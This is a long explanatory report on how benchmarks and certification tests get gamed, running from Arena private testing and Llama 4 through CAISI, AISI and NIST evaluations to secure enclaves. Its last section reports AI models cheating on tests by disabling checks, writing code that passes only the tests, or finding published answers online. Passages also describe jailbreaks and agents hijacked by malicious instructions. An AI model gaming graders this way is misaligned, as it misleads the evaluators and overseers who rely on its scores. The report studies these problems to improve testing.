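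Arena also denied favouring large companies. It pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew they could test privately. Both accounts could be true, since a written policy doesn't help a developer that hasn't read it or can't afford to build 27 versions.

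Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three versions at a time. Arena's rules dated 30 April 2026 (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*) still allow private tests of several versions and let developers withdraw them. But if a developer releases a model that it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer also can't stop the test of a model that is already public.

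The new votes remove the luck from a score because they test the winning version again. They don't show how many versions failed, and the developer keeps any advantage from having chosen the version whose style most appeals to Arena's voters. According to The Decoder, the organisers approve of this kind of selection because it helps developers give people what they prefer. That view is reasonable for a popularity ranking, but a medical regulator would be more worried, because a version chosen for its score on one set of scans may not be the best one for patients.

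### Testing one product and selling another

Llama 4 is also a clear example of a tested model differing from the released one. Meta submitted a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" to LMArena, where it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the submitted version's answers. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

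The fall in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often have very close scores. Meta had also labelled its entry as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported by The Decoder).

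Version locking is the usual protection against this. The developer gives the finished product a version number, the holder tests that exact version, and the certificate covers nothing else. If the developer changes the product, it has to register a new version, and the regulator decides whether the change needs another test.

A version number is only a label, so the holder also needs a way to check the files. A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the string is 64 characters long, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string. The holder can publish the fingerprint of the version it tested. A hospital can then calculate the fingerprint of its own copy and compare the two, without seeing the source code or any test cases.

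Matching fingerprints show that the files are the same, but the product may still behave differently. If the threshold for flagging a patient is in a separate settings file, someone could change the product's sensitivity without changing the main program. The fingerprint should therefore cover the settings and any other software the product depends on. Even this would not have detected Volkswagen's original scheme, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road.

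Fingerprints are also of little use if the product runs on the developer's own servers, where customers can't reach the files. Arena instead requires a developer that wants a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and it removes the model if it finds that they differ. Even an unchanged model may need a new score if it runs somewhere else. In August 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena replaced the scores of two image-generating models, which it had measured through another company's service, with scores from the models' own service.

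A regulator can check a product more directly by buying a copy through the same channels as a hospital and running it on the secret cases. It should compare the answers case by case rather than just the scores. Suppose that, on 1,000 cases, an altered product gets 20 wrong that the certified version got right, and 10 right that the certified version got wrong. Its accuracy falls by one percentage point, say from 90% to 89%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. But if the software is supposed to give the same answer to the same case every time, 30 changed answers show that something is different. The regulator would then have to rule out harmless causes, such as different hardware.

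### Which countermeasure stops what

| Countermeasure | Known content | Recognisable conditions | Publishing the best of many | A different product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen test content | Stops it | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Varied, realistic conditions | Helps if the content varies too | Stops most of it | No effect | No effect |
| Registering every submission | No effect | No effect | Exposes it | Identifies the version tested |
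| Checks on products bought on the market | Catches it if the cases are new | Catches it if conditions are normal | Gives a fresh score | Catches it |
| Penalties | Deter it if detection is likely | Deter it if detection is likely | Deter it if the rules forbid it | Deter it if detection is likely |

Unseen content and varied conditions protect against different tricks, so a holder needs both. Varying the conditions is harder, because a holder can only vary what it controls. NIST can change its photographs easily but can't reproduce every airport. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) offers an easier approach for cars, a seven-step series of vehicle tests designed to reveal whether software has changed the emission controls inappropriately. A holder of medical cases could similarly run the same scans with different dates, at different speeds and in a different order, and the answers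 should stay the same if the product isn't gaming the test.

Reading the software can reveal tricks that no test triggers. Contag and colleagues built a tool to search engine software for Volkswagen's method and found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 files. But they already knew what to look for. They examined the Fiat's software themselves and found no trace of Volkswagen's method, so a search for that method would have missed the Fiat's timer. Searching an AI model for a hidden rule would be harder still, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers rather than on instructions that a person wrote.

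A register of submissions should record the version, date and result of every test, including those the developer abandoned, so that the regulator can adjust the pass mark for the number of attempts. The register can't cover tests that a company runs on its own data, but those don't need to be recorded, because a version chosen on other cases has no lucky advantage on the secret ones. Keeping the register takes little work, since the holder runs every test itself.

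Penalties can deter all four kinds of gaming, but only if developers expect to get caught. For example, a scheme that would earn a company $50 million and carry a $155 million penalty is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 32%. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties on top of earlier settlements of $15.7 billion, a total of about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars. Volkswagen's scheme still lasted nearly ten years, presumably because those involved thought they were unlikely to get caught.

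Certification tests did not catch Volkswagen's cheating, which an outside study exposed, or the alleged cheating by eClinicalWorks, which a whistleblower brought to court. A regulator that relies on penalties should therefore protect whistleblowers and make it easy for outsiders to test products, as well as setting large fines. Volkswagen's settlement with the EPA required the company to test its cars in use with portable equipment of the kind the outside study had used.

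### When preparation becomes gaming

Developers can prepare for a test without gaming it if the preparation would also help on new cases from the product's intended use. A company that expects a test on drug codes improves its product if it loads a complete drug database, but improves only its test result if it types in just the 16 codes on the test.

Learning how the labellers think is harder to judge. A developer of eye software can raise its score on NIFDC's test by learning where the readers put the line between mild and moderate retinopathy. If hospitals use the same line, patients benefit too. If the line is only a habit of the 15 ophthalmologists who labelled the photographs, only the score improves. The holder can reduce this problem by publishing its definitions, so companies don't have to infer them from their scores.

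Singh and colleagues trained versions of a language model on different mixtures of examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the share of examples from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena examples gave limited benefits on other tasks, which shows how specific the gains from practice can be. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the public ranking.

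The experiment shows that practising on similar questions can double a win rate without a comparable gain elsewhere. This isn't cheating if the developer claims only that people like its chatbot's answers, but it would be misleading to present the higher win rate as evidence that the model is better at everything.

Access to practice material also affects fairness. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. Private testing adds to the imbalance because developers receive user questions for each version they enter. When the researchers ran three versions instead of one, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

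A published practice set gives every developer the same material and, like MIDRC's open collection, lets them fix technical problems without using the secret cases. If NIFDC had published one in 2018, other companies could have learned some of what Airdoc may have learned by helping to set up the database. But if the practice cases are too similar to the secret ones, for example because both come from the same hospitals, scores will rise more than the products improve.

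A holder can measure how much of a product's improvement carries over to other hospitals by including secret cases from hospitals that contributed nothing to the practice set. Suppose that after practising, a product's accuracy rises from 80% to 88% on secret cases from the practice hospitals, but only from 80% to 82% on secret cases from the others. Most of the gain is then specific to the practice hospitals, and the 82% is a better guide to how the product will perform elsewhere.

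For a medical test, it seems best to publish the task, the definitions and a small practice set, but withhold the sources of some secret cases. A practice set with a few dozen examples of each category would show developers roughly how the readers separate the categories, but would be too small to train most products. Emissions regulators published the whole speed pattern so that independent laboratories could repeat the test fairly, and Volkswagen's engineers used it to recognise the test. In a 2015 letter, the EPA kept the standard tests and added others that manufacturers couldn't predict.

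## Private government tests of frontier models and what they have found

Governments that test frontier models combine public benchmarks, which any developer can practise on, with private ones, as the EPA does in its emissions tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, does most of this work. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. It recently changed its name again, as shown in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it published its main evaluations as CAISI.

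CAISI's results have no legal effect. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre works with developers through voluntary agreements, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House has declined to release key documents about its own voluntary testing framework.

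To certify models, a government would have to make the test compulsory, set a pass mark and bar failing models from the market. CAISI does none of this, though its work may influence what the government buys. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

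In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI built the private ones with universities and other federal agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. DeepSeek's models also had weaker safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When used as an agent, completing tasks with tools such as email, the same DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions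 meant to divert it from its task.

President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick presented this one as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The results may still be accurate, but a tester with that kind of political backing has to expect doubts about benchmarks that nobody else can see.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026

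CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. V4 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are the percentages each model scored:

| Benchmark | Task | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
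|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
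| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI built PortBench itself. The model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the abstract puzzles, which are "semi-private", meaning that a limited number of outsiders may have seen them.

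On the six public benchmarks at the bottom of the table, V4 averaged 88%, about level with Opus 4.6 and four points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it was 16 and 17 points behind Opus 4.6, and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks it had chosen, made V4 look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind.

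V4's widest gap with GPT-5.5 was 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult challenges that CAISI drew from a university's cybersecurity platform and later described as public. The gaps on both non-public tests were smaller. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and estimated its overall score from the results.

### How the scores became an eight-month lag

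CAISI combined the scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the candidates and benchmark tasks as the questions. With θ for a model's ability and δ for a task's difficulty,

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

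A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI found the ability and difficulty values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older tests that aren't in the table. It then put ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

V4 scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. The lag is calculated from release dates. V4's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

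American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. V4's statistical margin of error of ±28 points therefore equals only about half a month of progress in either direction.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. CAISI weighted the five areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally. If only the nine benchmarks in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would each make up a fifth of the total and PortBench a tenth. The three benchmarks where V4 did badly would then make up half the total. Without them, V4 would probably have matched Opus 4.6, which was about two months old.

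The formula also assumes that a more able model has better odds of success on every task, by the same factor. V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and much lower at rewriting programs, and no single ability score can describe both results. Eight months is a fair summary of V4's lag on this suite, but the lag for any one use may differ.

### What the gap between public and private scores could mean

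V4 may have done better on public benchmarks because test questions or answers got into its training data. DeepSeek may instead have tuned the model to the style of popular tests without using the actual questions. Or V4 may be better at the skills the public tests measure. CAISI calls its two non-public tests uncontaminated, which makes their scores more trustworthy but doesn't prove that contamination raised the public scores.

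Results for other models make contamination a less convincing explanation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model and adds scores for two newer American ones. Together with the V4 results, they allow a comparison of seven models on the two software benchmarks:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
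| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The score of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell about as much as V4's between the public and the private test. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but was 17 points behind it on the private one. If a large drop were proof of contamination, it would implicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well. All of these companies' models may have been trained on SWE-Bench problems, since the problems are real faults in open-source software and the fixes are online. But PortBench may also just be harder and require something that cheaper models lack.

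PortBench is imprecise too. V4 scored 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 54%. That is precise enough to show that V4 was behind GPT-5.5, but not to rank V4 against GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI's test setup could account for part of the gap. PortBench requires a model to work as an agent, and CAISI ran every model with the same off-the-shelf agent software and a fixed computing budget, which may suit some models better than others. To rule out configuration errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, but that is a multiple-choice test, so the check wouldn't reveal a problem with the agent software. Small details can matter. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by its developer, Z.ai.

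New test problems could distinguish between the three explanations. SWE-Bench Verified draws on 12 software projects. A tester could collect bugs found in those projects after V4's release, along with bugs from unrelated projects presented in a different format.

| New problems | If V4 had seen the old ones | If DeepSeek tuned V4 to the test's style | If V4 is better at fixing faults than rewriting programs |
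|---|---|---|---|
| From the same 12 projects | Score falls | Score mostly holds | Score holds |
| From other projects, in another format | Score falls | Score falls | Score holds |

The new problems might be harder for every model, as with the rebuilt image collections, so the tester would have to check whether V4's score drops more than those of similar models. V4 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 74% and 73% on the old problems. If they scored 60% and 70% on new ones from the same projects, V4's drop would be 11 points larger, which would be good evidence of contamination. The tester could also give V4 the first half of an old problem's text and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If V4 also did badly on program-rewriting tasks that someone else had written, PortBench's quirks would be a less likely cause of its low score there.

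### Whether anyone else can check the results

DeepSeek can rerun GPQA-Diamond if it disagrees with CAISI's score, but it can't rerun PortBench. CAISI promised in May 2026 to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report on GLM-5.2 still covers the test in two sentences. DeepSeek therefore can't find out whether the tasks were fair, whether the hidden checks had errors, or whether V4 failed for a trivial reason such as a missing software package.

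CAISI says it committed to the overall suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. If so, it could not have run 20 benchmarks and published only the nine that suited it. That is a good safeguard against selective reporting, and DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks lacks it. But the commitment doesn't show that PortBench is a sound test, and outsiders have to trust that CAISI made it. CAISI could let them verify this without revealing any tasks by publishing a dated cryptographic hash of the test files before each evaluation.

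A commitment also covers only one evaluation. By July, CAISI had removed ARC-AGI-2 from its table of results and added ExploitBench, a public hacking test. Of the nine tests that measured capability, PortBench was then the only private one.

CAISI's results offer some evidence of good faith. The 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. It also reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2.

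Outside checks would still be useful, because even careful testers get different scores at different times. CAISI's July report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. A joint assessment with the UK two weeks later scores it at 24%. The difference may come from a new run or different settings. Anyone with enough computing power can investigate it because ExploitBench is public, but only CAISI could investigate a similar discrepancy on PortBench.

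As a partial remedy, NIST recommends that evaluators share a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest secret, or at least publish their configurations and explain how they looked for cheating. NIST has described agents in CAISI's own tests cheating by finding solutions online.

PortBench may also be better hidden from Chinese developers than from American ones. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the tasks never reached DeepSeek or Z.ai. It queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If either company could see and keep those queries, its later models would have an advantage over DeepSeek's.

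### The UK's hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can check part of CAISI's conclusion with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports July 2026 results from two kinds of test. The first is a set of separate hacking tasks. AISI used 70 of them so that it could compare new models with old ones, and gave each model five attempts at each task. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, so solving one more of those raises a model's expert score by 12.5 points.

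The second kind consists of AISI's simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI also expresses its results as a lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives a separate estimate for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Model | Tester | What the test covered | Lag |
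|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five areas | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four areas | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
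| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

All three testers found that the open-weight models were months behind, so that conclusion doesn't depend on PortBench. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's two current hacking benchmarks were public, while AISI used its own tasks. Both found the model comparable to Opus 4.6, so secrecy made no visible difference there. The size of the lag varied more between types of test (separate tasks versus a long simulated attack) than between the two governments.

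AISI's figures are only a partial check on CAISI, because they cover hacking and the two bodies work closely together. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

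The institutes published this assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model downloadable. The timing resembles that of a pre-market test, but the assessment set no conditions for the release. AISI's own results have no legal effect either. AISI sets no pass mark, and its study of open-weight models ends with a warning to organisations to strengthen their defences while they have time.

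CAISI went on to assess GLM-5.3 in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found it more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and reached a similar view from their own tests.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

Another part of NIST has started a programme much more like its face recognition tests. NIST (2026) published its plan for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July, inviting developers to submit models for testing on data they have never seen. Outside organisations supply the data and propose the tasks, and in return learn how leading models handle them. A supplier knows its own data, so NIST would need to stop it from entering a model in a test that uses that data.

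Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material. NIST's *AITE Overview* says NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. As in face recognition testing, a developer therefore can't hide a poor score.

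The programme began with three tests and one open-source model from autumn 2025, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Area | What the model has to decide | Cases | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether an image shows no dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genetics | Whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
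| Public safety video | Whether three frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The model's genetics score of 0.56 is worse than guessing. NIST (2026) calculates the score by averaging the share of faulty lists that the model accepts and the share of correct lists that it rejects. Tossing a coin or always giving the same answer would score 0.5, and reversing all of the model's answers would improve its score to 0.44. With 10,000 cases, this result is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the model may be consistently misreading the images or the question.

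NIST chose the genetics images from difficult regions of the genome, so the score can't predict a model's error rate on typical DNA. More generally, NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks while the programme has so few tests.

NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests and to include the leading commercial models. An AITE score has no legal effect, and NIST says its reports are not approvals or endorsements of any product.

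### Private tests of dangerous help

Some private tests measure whether a model will help with something dangerous. Keeping these tests secret prevents a developer from training a model to refuse only the questions on the list. It also avoids publishing sensitive biology questions that could help someone planning harm. CAISI keeps a private set of such biology questions and another of 30 malicious hacking requests. The hacking set is so small that a model that refused all 30 might still comply with up to about 11% of similar requests.

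The wording of a request also affected the result. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on real browser software and stated no malicious purpose. A test with only openly malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much stronger.

Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, under a research agreement with CAISI, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, such as how to synthesise a substance. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale says it has withheld the questions so that models can't have seen them. But Scale also builds tests for private customers and knows the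 questions, so keeping them secret depends on the company as well as the government.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models generally answered about 50% correctly, and the best model about 67%. When a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it still answered in most cases. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

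A model that answers more of this test's questions correctly is more useful to both honest and dangerous chemists, so high accuracy isn't straightforwardly good. Accuracy also doesn't measure uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using the model. A novice might be unable to follow a correct answer, or might have found it in a textbook anyway. Measuring uplift directly would require people to attempt tasks with and without the model. The FDA recommends a similar comparison for doctors who use software to read scans. NIST is taking comments on draft practices for measuring uplift until 22 February 2027.

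A DualChem score has no legal effect. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government is responsible for analysing the results and making the policy decisions.

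## Why frontier models are harder to test in secret

NIST can test face recognition software in secret because the developer hands over a complete program that runs offline. The program has one known task and can't look up answers or detect that it is being tested. A frontier model has no fixed task, usually stays on its developer's servers, may search the internet, and often detects signs that it is being tested.

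### Questions sent to the developer

Testing a model through its developer's online service gives the developer every question in readable form. If the developer stores queries and later trains a model on stored text, the questions can end up in the training data by accident.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and 2026 work showing that contamination inflates scores more in larger models. Neither result shows that developers train on testers' queries, because public questions can reach training data in many ways.

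The easiest remedy is a no-logging agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the questions. Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such agreements and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. That may well be true, but a tester can't check whether a backup or an error log kept a copy. A cautious tester would have to treat each question as used once it reached a developer's server, and write new ones for that developer's next model.

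A government could instead run the model on its own machines. This is easy with open-weight models, which CAISI downloads. For other models, the developer would have to hand over the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who obtained a copy could run the model. Some outside evaluators get access to weights for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal activity, but Trask and colleagues know of no evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model to keep a benchmark secret.

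Developers have good reason to refuse to hand over their weights, since a laboratory that held several companies' weights would be an obvious target for thieves. The laboratory would also need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory would need 13 of them just to hold the model.

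CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Early access gives the government more time, but it doesn't by itself change whose computers receive the test questions.

### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In principle, a developer can put its model in one and a tester can add the questions, without either seeing what the other put in. The process has five steps:

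1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list. This signed list is called an attestation.
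4. The developer and the tester each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to run. If they match, the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends out the agreed results and shuts down.

The encryption keeps outsiders from seeing what is inside, but the software running there could still send out the test questions. Both sides therefore need to read the source code before they approve the software. They also need to be able to rebuild the software from that code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise, a matching fingerprint shows only that the software hasn't changed, not what it does.

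Reading the code is a problem if it contains trade secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of test, lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The tester then knows that the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere, even without knowing exactly how the model works.

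An enclave still requires some trust. The chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the computer could defeat it by working together, and so could anyone who obtained the chip's secret key. Earlier kinds of enclave also had security flaws.

### What the enclave pilots achieved

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The trial had no real secrets to protect. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for AISI's questions.

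With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and computing the answers took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time preparing, reviewing and approving the test. The method also let the researcher running the test see the model's design, which wouldn't matter for GPT-2 but would for an unreleased model.

In March 2026, the US government's CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined (CAISI, 2026). They will use OpenMined's software to study ways to test AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. CAISI expects the results to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement doesn't mention any particular model, pilot or budget, and it doesn't mean that CAISI can already test closed models this way.

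In August 2026 Google announced the first such tests in which both the model's weights and the test prompts were secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, had never run on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

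According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. But AVERI had to trust Google more than the theory requires, because it accepted code for running the model that it could not fully inspect. Some of that code used proprietary components, and rewriting them would have taken too much work.

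Google also owned the cloud computers, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is most convincing when whoever runs the computer has no stake in the test, but Google's own model was being tested. A regulator could reduce this problem by renting the enclave from a different cloud company. The regulator would also be wise to control the enclave, because whoever launches it can switch it off, and a developer might be tempted to do so if a test were going badly.

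Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, put the extra computing at under 5%, citing the chip's manufacturer. They say legal agreements and code review now hold the method back more than computing does, but they don't quantify either.

The larger uncertainty is whether the method will work for the biggest models. The 2026 pilots used a single H100, while a trillion-parameter model would need a group of enclaves that exchange data. According to the paper on the 2024 trial, the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model. Agents would also be harder to test because they may need a web browser or a simulated company network. The testers would have to build these inside the enclave or let some data out.

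### When the model finds the answer itself

Even if the developer never sees a question, the model may find the answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call it cheating when a model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the test should measure and how the testers built it. They don't claim that the model intends to deceive anyone. They divide such cases into two categories:

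- **Solution contamination:** the model gets hold of information that improperly reveals the answer, for example by finding a published solution online.
- **Grader gaming:** the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, and gets credit without doing what the task was meant to require.

Solution contamination happens while the test is running, unlike the contamination of training data, so it can affect even a question written after the model's release. If the question describes a real software fault that someone has since fixed, a model with internet access may find the fix.

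CAISI searched its old test records for both kinds of cheating and published these rates in late 2025:

| Benchmark | What models did | Category | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Looked up newer code in which the fault was already fixed | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
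| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that worked only for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (software attacks) | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, since CAISI's search may have missed some cases. The averages also combine models that cheated at different rates. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that wouldn't have fixed the fault, while CAISI found no such cases for the other four models it checked. Cheating can therefore change a ranking even when it is rare overall. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, so a model that always found a loophole in one of them would gain 6.7 percentage points over an equally skilled model that didn't.

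Keeping questions secret does little to prevent grader gaming, because a model can exploit a scoring flaw just as well on a question it has never seen. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench included private tasks and still had the highest rate of grader gaming in the table. Cutting off internet access does not prevent every case of solution contamination either. On Cybench, CAISI found that models had discovered an answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

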